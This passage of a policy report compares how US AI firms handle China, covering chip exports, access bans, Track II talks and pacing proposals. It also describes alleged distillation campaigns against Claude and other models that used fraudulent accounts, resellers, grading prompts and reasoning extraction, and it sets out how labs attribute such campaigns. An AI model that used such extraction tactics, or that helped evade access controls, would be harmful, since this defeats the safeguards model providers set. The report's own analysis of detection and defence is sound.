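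Amodei considered a similar idea in his September essay. According to Parekh, he thought it would be hard to give a global body for testing models before release the power to enforce its decisions, but that a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles, was at the edge of what was possible. Unlike Amodei, Hassabis does not make a slowdown conditional on the American lead, so under his plan it could continue after Chinese labs had caught up.

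In February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI. The next month, Google told the White House that the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme for chips put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. It wanted controls that protected national security without holding back American exports, a request that was more about third countries than about China.

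Google doesn't offer its Gemini app in mainland China, but Chinese developers can download the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which it has published since February 2024. DeepMind's earliest and best-known contact with China was in May 2017, when it took its Go-playing program AlphaGo to Wuzhen, near Shanghai, to play Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Since then, it has said little in public about direct contact with Chinese labs.

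Hassabis has commented more often on how good the Chinese models are. In February 2025 he called DeepSeek's claim to have built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind" (quoted in Neowin, *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*). He named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu as evidence. But he saw no scientific breakthroughs from them, which he blamed on mindset rather than a shortage of talent or hardware (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *DeepMind CEO*).

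The second half of this judgement depends on what counts as a breakthrough. No Chinese lab has produced anything as influential as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. But Chinese labs have done more than copy. In 2024 DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method that needs less computing power, which developers elsewhere adopted, and Mistral has since built on DeepSeek's model design.

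Later estimates of the gap differ. In September, ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that China was closing it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could widen to up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Both could be right, since the US tightened its chip rules between the two reports. Nine months would still be "a matter of months", and too short for the year or two of extra safety work that Amodei wanted.

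In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind from Hassabis, who became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis's latest statement, on December 1, was a short post supporting Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human instruction. According to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), Hassabis called for human oversight and for safety standards that keep up with the technology, and said he looked forward to working with governments, though he didn't say which ones.

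### Microsoft

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts will win the AI contest (Smith, 2025). He argued that if the US limits how many chips a friendly country can buy, that country will turn to Chinese suppliers and may stay with them. He therefore wanted to remove the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule but keep its security standards for data centres. Tiber Creek Group (2025), summarising the hearing, reports that he called for effective export controls and reform of the rule. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* reports a similar message from the executives of OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD, who testified beside him.

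Smith asked for more exports to third countries, but Microsoft has been stricter about China itself. In November 2025 it publicly backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling any to China. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Microsoft is one of the largest American buyers, so the bill would have given it priority over Chinese customers.

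In January 2026, Smith warned that Chinese companies were winning users outside the West with cheap open models. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's share of use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. The estimate supports his claim that adoption matters, but it also suggests that price may have more influence than chip rules on which models people in poorer countries use.

Microsoft treats Chinese models as products it can sell once it controls where they run. It added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure cloud within days of the model becoming famous, but it bars its own employees from using the DeepSeek app. Smith told the senators that the app could send data back to China and produce content people would associate with Chinese propaganda, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft: Open Public Government Data For AI Training*. Running the model on Microsoft's own computers avoids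 the data risk, because nothing is sent to Hangzhou. Propaganda is harder to remove, since it can be in the model itself. Smith said Microsoft had modified the model to deal with harmful side effects.

Microsoft has also been more willing than OpenAI to serve Chinese customers. When OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, Microsoft said eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through Azure.

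Microsoft has had unusually close contact with Chinese AI researchers because it has employed many of them. In 1998 it opened a research lab in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia. Four researchers at the lab published ResNet in 2015, a way of training very deep neural networks that was adopted across the field. Wang Jian, who built Alibaba's cloud business, had also worked at the lab. American critics see this history as a leak of expertise to China. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats invite Microsoft to advise Congress on CCP AI race* accuses Microsoft of training people who went on to pro-Communist Party enterprises and of doing AI research with a university run by the Chinese military.

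The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had debated the laboratory's future and decided to keep it. They had restricted its work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and it no longer hired students from universities with military ties. Smith defended the arrangement as combining guardrails with engagement. The laboratory shows that an American company can work with Chinese researchers for decades despite political pressure, but ordinary research is easier to share than the safety testing of an unreleased frontier model.

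Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who became chief executive of Microsoft AI in 2024, rejects much of the language in Smith's testimony. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024, he said that if Washington assumes there can only be a new Cold War, "it will become a self-fulfilling prophecy". He argued that China will expect hostility and prepare for it, and both sides will escalate. He acknowledged that the two countries have different values, but said, "We have to find ways to cooperate." Kowatek's *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says he loves Sam Altman*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, also quotes him saying that if dialogue slowed AI down by 6 to 18 months or longer, it would be "time well spent".

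Political scientists call the process Suleyman describes a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The idea explains how two countries that would both prefer restraint can end up racing. It is less useful for deciding what to do if one of them wants to dominate, since the other's restraint then gives it an opening. Suleyman proposes trying cooperation first, but he hasn't said what Microsoft should do about chips in the meantime.

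In September 2023, while he ran the start-up Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman told the Financial Times that the US should let companies buy Nvidia's chips only if they agreed to minimum standards for using AI safely. Under that plan, a Chinese lab could have bought the chips if it accepted the standards, whereas Anthropic's coalition would also require China to change how it governs.

In November 2025, Suleyman again rejected the idea of a race to AGI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). The next month he said in an interview that a race implies a zero-sum contest, whereas the technology spreads everywhere at once, according to the notes in *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). Smith would probably reply that customers still have to choose a cloud provider. Both could be right, because Suleyman is mostly talking about who can build powerful AI and Smith about who gets to sell it. But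 a Chinese official trying to learn Microsoft's position will hear one answer from Smith, who speaks for the company in Congress, and another from Suleyman.

### Meta

For several years Meta made the clearest argument that publishing American models would help the United States against China. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, set it out in an open letter in July 2024. He argued that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because Chinese spies are skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies couldn't stop the theft. He thought closing them would mainly hurt American start-ups and universities. He wanted the United States to build openly and innovate faster, with its leading companies working closely with the government, so that America and its allies kept a lasting first-mover advantage. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he added that the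 world would settle on one open standard and that it should be American.

The American Edge Project, a group that Meta has backed with millions of dollars, also campaigned on this message. The group warned that "America can't lose this race to China" and said that the country that dominates in both open and closed AI "will define the future" (Axios, 2025).

In November 2024, Reuters exposed a weakness in this argument when it reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta had no way to enforce the ban in China. The company replied that one outdated model was irrelevant given China's own huge investment in AI. It was probably right about that model, but the same reply wouldn't work for the frontier models that Zuckerberg hoped to publish.

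Meta then moved away from open models. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Bloomberg reported in December that Meta was using Qwen, among other models, to help train its next model. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its new generation of models, but kept the weights private and said only that it hoped to open-source later versions.

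Zuckerberg's point about theft still stands, and it now applies to Meta's own closed model. His forecast about a global standard looks even more accurate than it did in 2025, although Chinese companies have come closest to setting that standard. Bessent later made much the same case for American open models, but Meta no longer releases its best work openly.

Alexandr Wang, who has led Meta's AI work since the summer of 2025, was already known for tougher language. On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page Washington Post advertisement that read, "America must win the AI war." He was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells to the Pentagon, so the slogan shouldn't count as Meta's position.

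Wang's longer writing is also more cautious than the advertisement. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. It says that if one country tried to gain a monopoly, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. It calls for the United States and China to recognise this and hold back. It also calls for governments to track advanced chips as closely as nuclear material, which is nearer to Anthropic's position than to Nvidia's.

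Meta has said little about chip controls. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that the controls had forced DeepSeek to put its effort into getting more out of weaker chips. He thought this was why DeepSeek had no model that handled images as well as text. His account is evidence that the controls slow Chinese labs, but he didn't ask for stricter ones. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke by video at the same Beijing conference as Altman in June 2023. Meta has proposed no international agreement with China.

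### xAI

xAI has hardly any China policy apart from what Elon Musk says, and Musk has changed his emphasis. He visited Beijing at the end of May 2023, mainly as the head of Tesla, and met several ministers. A few days later he said he had discussed the risks of AI with senior leaders there and understood that China would start to regulate it. In July 2023, the month he announced xAI, he told two members of Congress in a live audio discussion that China was willing to work within a cooperative international framework for AI.

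Musk said he had appealed to the Communist Party's interest in its own survival. He had told the officials that if someone built a digital superintelligence in China, it would run the country in place of the party. He thought this had resonated with them. Amodei relied on the same motive in December 2026, when he suggested that China would restrain its own AI.

China published rules for generative AI that July, but they only weakly support Musk's account. Regulators had issued a draft in April, before his trip. The rules cover services offered to the public and are largely about content, which must reflect "core socialist values". They don't limit how capable a model can be. Musk's claim about international regulation rests on his own report of private meetings, and officials have little reason to tell a large foreign investor they won't cooperate. At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November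 2023, he praised the British government for inviting China and called its presence essential.

Since then he has talked about China mostly as a competitor. In August 2025 he predicted on X that Chinese companies would be xAI's toughest rivals, because China has far more electricity than America and is very good at building hardware. In January 2026 he said that, on current trends, China would have far more AI compute than the rest of the world. By contrast, the United States is well ahead of Chinese firms in 2030 in all of Rhodium Group's later scenarios.

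Musk hasn't drawn a clear conclusion about chip exports, and his usual response to China's electricity supply is to build faster. xAI published the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, so Chinese developers can use these older models. In September 2026, Musk supported Amodei's call for pacing but didn't repeat his own 2023 claim that Beijing would join.

### Mistral

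Mistral sells itself to European governments and businesses as a way to avoid depending on American providers. For Mistral, the American view of AI as a race between two countries leaves out these customers, the ones it cares about most. If one country has to win, Europe ends up buying from the winner, and Mistral would like Europe to have another choice.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the idea that Chinese AI lags America's a "fairy tale" at Davos in January 2026, the same week Hassabis put the gap at months. Mensch thought Chinese open models were probably worrying American chief executives. He has an interest in this view, because Mistral's business depends on customers believing that open models can compete with the best closed ones.

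In another interview that month, he described open development as something in which companies build on each other's work more than they compete. As an example, he said DeepSeek's V3 model had drawn on a mixture-of-experts design that Mistral released at the start of 2024. This kind of design splits a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text, which saves computation. DeepSeek published its own version within days of Mistral's paper, so Mensch was probably claiming too much credit. There is clearer evidence that Mistral borrowed from DeepSeek, since Mistral Large 3, released with open weights in December 2025, closely follows V3's architecture.

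Both companies had published their work, so the exchange required no treaty or meeting. However, this is cooperation on capabilities, and a lab that adopts a rival's architecture doesn't learn how the rival tests for danger.

Mistral has said very little about American chip controls on China and has not proposed a safety agreement that includes Beijing. Its largest shareholder since September 2025 has been ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that the controls restrict.

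### The seven companies compared

In Seoul in May 2024, all seven companies and the Chinese lab Zhipu were among 16 companies that signed a set of international safety commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and each company set its own thresholds, which helps explain why Western and Chinese competitors could both sign. Signing them is still the clearest action Meta and Mistral have taken on international agreement.

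| Company | Chips | Product access | Contact with Chinese experts | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov 2026: Amodei backs three bills to tighten controls | Sept 2025: bars companies with majority Chinese ownership | May 2026: favours safety dialogue "when possible" | Sept 2026: wants verified global pacing, limited by the US lead |
| OpenAI | Mar 2025: asks Washington to keep China out of American AI; Aug 2025: Altman doubts chip controls work | July 2024: cuts off developers in China | June 2023: Altman asks Chinese researchers to help with alignment | Nov 2026: proposes limits for "every frontier lab" |
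| Google DeepMind | Mar 2025: Google wants lighter rules for US cloud companies | Feb 2024: publishes Gemma weights, open to Chinese developers | May 2017: AlphaGo match in Wuzhen; little said since | July 2026: Hassabis proposes a US standards body, then shared world standards |
| Microsoft | Nov 2025: backs giving US buyers priority over China | July 2024: keeps OpenAI models available to eligible Chinese customers | Jan 2024: keeps its Beijing laboratory, with limits | June 2024: Suleyman urges cooperation, without a specific plan |
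| Meta | Apr 2025: Zuckerberg says controls cost DeepSeek effort; no clear request | Apr 2026: keeps Muse Spark's weights private, after years of open Llama models | June 2023: LeCun speaks at a Beijing conference | May 2024: signs the Seoul commitments |
| xAI | Jan 2026: Musk predicts a Chinese lead in compute; no clear position on exports | Aug 2025: publishes Grok 2.5 weights | May 2023: Musk meets ministers in Beijing | July 2023: Musk says China would join a framework; Sept 2026: backs pacing |
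| Mistral | Little said | Dec 2025: publishes Mistral Large 3 weights | Jan 2026: Mensch describes open labs building on each other's work; no formal talks announced | May 2024: signs the Seoul commitments |

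## What the companies do: private talks, access bans and copying accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both met Chinese experts in private, but both also bar Chinese customers and accuse Chinese labs of copying their models. These experts come mostly from universities, think tanks and safety groups, while the bans and accusations affect developers. Any joint slowdown would need those developers to take part, but hardly any safety talks between them and the American labs have become public.

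### Private talks

The best-known talks took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, which cites the Financial Times. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation specialising in conflict regions such as the Middle East, led the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

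The participants discussed the risks and misuse of AI and ways to encourage investment in safety research. No agreement or joint project is known to have followed. Google DeepMind received a briefing but didn't take part, DailyAI reported. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and DeepSeek was founded only in the month of the first meeting. The American staff were therefore talking to academics who could pass arguments on to Beijing but couldn't speak for a Chinese lab.

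In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account of the trip. The delegation also met with technology companies in New York and Washington. It discussed Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of an internationally coordinated slowdown.

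Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Amodei's and Altman's proposals depend on the answers. Concordia knows the Chinese labs well but can't commit them to anything, and neither side announced any result from the visit.

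Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI, Maxwell reported, and Concordia has briefed it on a survey of AI safety in China. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, presented research on international cooperation at DeepMind and wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's Charter, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Anthropic didn't respond when Politico asked about Concordia.

Anthropic attended a closed Track II dialogue in Singapore in April 2026, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff there for access to Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws, and the staff refused. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, citing the New York Times, reports that the exchange alarmed the White House National Security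 Council. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

Anthropic was giving Mythos only to selected partners, so a refusal didn't require a special policy on China. But the episode helps explain why such talks rarely produce anything practical. A Chinese institution could want a model that finds security holes either to protect its own banks or to break into someone else's. Anthropic's staff could discuss risks in general without having to determine which purpose an institution had.

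### Who may use the models

OpenAI had never offered its services in China, but many Chinese developers used intermediaries to reach its API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. In June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from July 9. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered free use of their own models or help switching to them. Because OpenAI's block depended on where a request came from, a Chinese company could still route its requests through another country. Microsoft also kept serving eligible Chinese customers through Azure.

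Anthropic closed part of this gap in September 2025 by barring any organisation controlled by companies from an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. That includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. A Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company therefore can't buy Claude, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore. A Singapore start-up with Chinese founders and mostly American investors can buy it, unless a company in China controls the start-up some other way.

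The word "indirectly" is harder to apply. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. The Chinese company controls both, but its financial share of the software firm is only 36%. A test based on control at each level would bar the firm, while one that multiplies the shares would not. Anthropic's broader language about control suggests the stricter reading.

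The rule extended to the foreign subsidiaries of China's big technology groups. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, which a Singapore subsidiary offers abroad, lost access to Claude models that November. Anthropic has cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" for keeping its services out of China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic worried that the Chinese government could compel a Chinese parent company to hand over data or assist its intelligence services. The same reasoning applies to universities and safety institutes in China, so the ban also stops Chinese safety researchers from testing Claude through normal channels.

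On June 12, 2026, the US government barred everyone who wasn't a US national from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended access to the models in response. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's own rule is much narrower because it is based on company ownership rather than nationality, so a Chinese engineer at an American company can use Claude.

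### The copying accusations

According to the American labs, the bans didn't stop the Chinese developers they most wanted to keep out. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs through distillation, in a memo to the House committee on China. OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting round its defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

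Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it was after | What tied the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
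| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing against its product plans |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for almost four-fifths. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 samples it used to train smaller models alongside R1. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. In some, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so its model learns from Claude's judgement without copying Claude's answers. In others, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave it worked examples to train on.

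TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded when it published its story. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House China committee in April that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks.

Anthropic used the accusations to argue for its chip policy. It said that much of the fast progress of Chinese labs came from American models, so people were wrong to take that progress as evidence that export controls had failed. It added that distillation at scale takes advanced chips. This is partly right, because a lab needs compute to train on the answers it collects. But if a few million answers can replace some of a lab's own experiments, distillation also makes each Chinese chip more useful, and the controls hold China back less than Anthropic hopes.

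It also argued that distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because models learn to refuse dangerous requests by training on examples of refusals, and a lab that collects only coding answers doesn't collect those examples. The developer can still add its own safeguards. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which suggests that it was working on the restrictions the Chinese government cares about.

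### From company complaints to a government case

Anthropic said it was sharing technical evidence with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. American labs also share information on Chinese copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, citing Bloomberg, reports that sharing there has been limited because the companies don't know what antitrust law lets them exchange. It proposes that the competition authorities give a public assurance, like the one they gave in 2014 for information about cyberattacks. Chinese safety experts from Concordia have also briefed the forum.

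On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the complaint official in a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, PBS News (2026) reported. He promised to share information with the companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would give the government 180 days to identify the attackers and publish a list of them, and would let the president impose sanctions. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

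The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on "significant" amounts of data from Claude Fable 5.

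If so, Moonshot worked fast, since Fable 5 was still new when Washington restricted it on June 12 and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. But Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### How investigators attribute distillation

By Anthropic's description, an investigation goes roughly like this:

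1. The lab looks for traffic that ordinary customers don't produce. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.
2. It works out which accounts belong together. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.
3. It connects the accounts to a company through internet addresses, information attached to the requests, and sometimes reports from other firms that have seen the same users.
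4. It looks for signs that the answers went into training a model.

The third step is difficult because Chinese developers buy access through resellers, known in the Chinese grey market as "transfer stations", according to the American agencies. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic nevertheless attributed each campaign to a lab "with high confidence". Metadata that leads to named researchers is good evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic hasn't published it.

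A lab's staff may also use Claude for ordinary work. The agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software. That may break Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation. Requests to grade thousands of answers are much harder to explain as ordinary work.

Anthropic's evidence for the fourth step is strongest in MiniMax's case, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could compare the traffic with the launch. A model's own behaviour is weaker evidence. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but it could have learned that from the many ChatGPT conversations on the internet.

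None of this measures how much distillation helped. Only the Chinese lab could find out, by training the same model again without the data from American models and comparing the two. The agencies concluded that distillation was central because the campaigns were large and sophisticated, but that is weak evidence. Even ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. A small amount of data can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns how to reason or use tools, but token totals don't measure that effect.

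The September advisory also has mistakes that make it hard to rely on for which model a company copied, and when. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. The agencies may have meant later versions of the two models, but the dates still don't fit. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use. The agencies may have better evidence in classified files.

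Some evidence is independent of the American labs and agencies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

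These documents show that Chinese researchers distil American models and often say so openly. The documents don't confirm Anthropic's figures or show that the researchers used fraudulent accounts. Some researchers may have had legitimate access to OpenAI's models through Azure, though OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view seems more likely, given DeepSeek's published advances in training methods. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument that distilled abilities might not last as American labs get better at blocking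 the practice. That suggests only a partial test of the two views, because the tighter chip rules would explain a widening gap equally well.

### The replies

The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended distillation. Its embassy in Washington called Kratsios's accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3, the commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as Beijing's first direct response about K3. The ministry responded similarly to the September advisory, calling distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly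 opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Alibaba's researchers have published their use of GPT-4o, so a blanket denial is hard to maintain. Chinese officials were more flexible in private, though they made no concrete commitments. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique but that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

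They are right about the technique, and Anthropic and the American agencies agree with them. American labs distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The complaint is about distilling another company's model without permission and through false accounts, and "theft" is a strong word even for that. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, US copyright generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote alone, and OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the outputs they receive. A lab that trains a rival model on those outputs breaks a contract. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is easier to condemn, and may be fraud. Anthropic asked Congress in May to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law doesn't settle the question.

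The ministry also accused the United States of double standards. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes it as saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models". Meta has reportedly used Alibaba's Qwen to help train its own model. Airbnb runs a customer service agent on Qwen, and the coding company Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi. But Alibaba and Moonshot published these models for others to download and adapt, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave Chinese labs no such permission.

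The double-standards charge is stronger when it concerns books and journalism, because American labs trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking. A company that says training on a novelist's work is fair will have trouble explaining why training on Claude's answers is theft. The New York Times sued OpenAI over such training in 2023, and in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect its right to train on copyrighted material. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

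One possible answer comes from the June 2025 ruling that led to Anthropic's settlement. A federal judge found that training Claude on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, using false accounts for distillation would be wrong, but learning from the outputs might be acceptable. That would support Anthropic's complaint about how DeepSeek got access, but weaken the claim that Chinese labs steal capabilities whenever they learn from an American model.

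American companies and researchers have their own reasons to fear a broad crackdown. Academics also distil models. In 2023 a Stanford team trained Alpaca, a small Llama model, on 52,000 outputs from an OpenAI model for less than $600, and many university projects copied the method. The September advisory recommends that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a lab wrongly suspected university researchers, it would spoil their experiment without telling them. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because fraudsters often used them. These checks are reasonable, but they burden the outsiders best placed to find faults in Anthropic's models.

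Sanctions would burden businesses more. Just Security's article supports them but acknowledges that cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to the listed labs. Full blocking sanctions could also disrupt payments and hosting, and would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

When the administration threatened sanctions in July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter against "premature restrictions on open models", and OpenAI soon joined them, ChinaTechNews reported. Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei backed a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because he thought the people most likely to misuse a model weren't legitimate companies. MLex's *China warns US against sanctions on Chinese AI companies over model distillation* (2026) reports that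 China's commerce ministry cited the American companies' opposition in its defence. By November, the administration was considering a milder rule requiring American companies only to disclose which Chinese models they use.

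## How Chinese officials, scholars and engineers read the contrast

The commerce ministry's defence of distillation is part of a wider Chinese argument about what American AI companies want. In 2026 most of that argument was about Anthropic, and most of it was hostile, but several of the people making it accepted more of Amodei's case than their headlines suggest.

Chinese officials, scholars and engineers can't all speak equally freely. A ministry spokesman delivers an agreed government position. State media put the same position more bluntly and choose which experts to quote. University scholars can criticise an American company at length but have much less freedom to question whether Beijing's own AI plans are safe. Safety organisations such as Concordia AI need good relations with both Chinese officials and American labs. Independent technology writers have to satisfy the censors but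 otherwise write for readers and investors. Engineers seldom comment under their own names while working for a lab. Officials and state media produce much of the published material, so Chinese opinion probably looks more uniform than it is.

### The ministries

On September 14, two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about it. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the exchange in full. The reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted a slowdown, and cited Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that all sides should help make AI open, inclusive and beneficial. He said that confrontation, vicious competition and spreading "threat narratives" of every kind would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

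English-language reports, including ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), translated the first phrase as "fearmongering". The Chinese is more ambiguous, and Guo could have meant stories about China as a threat or about AI as a threat. Xinhua chose the second meaning by adding the words "artificial intelligence" to its headline, which made him sound as if he were dismissing the safety worry altogether.

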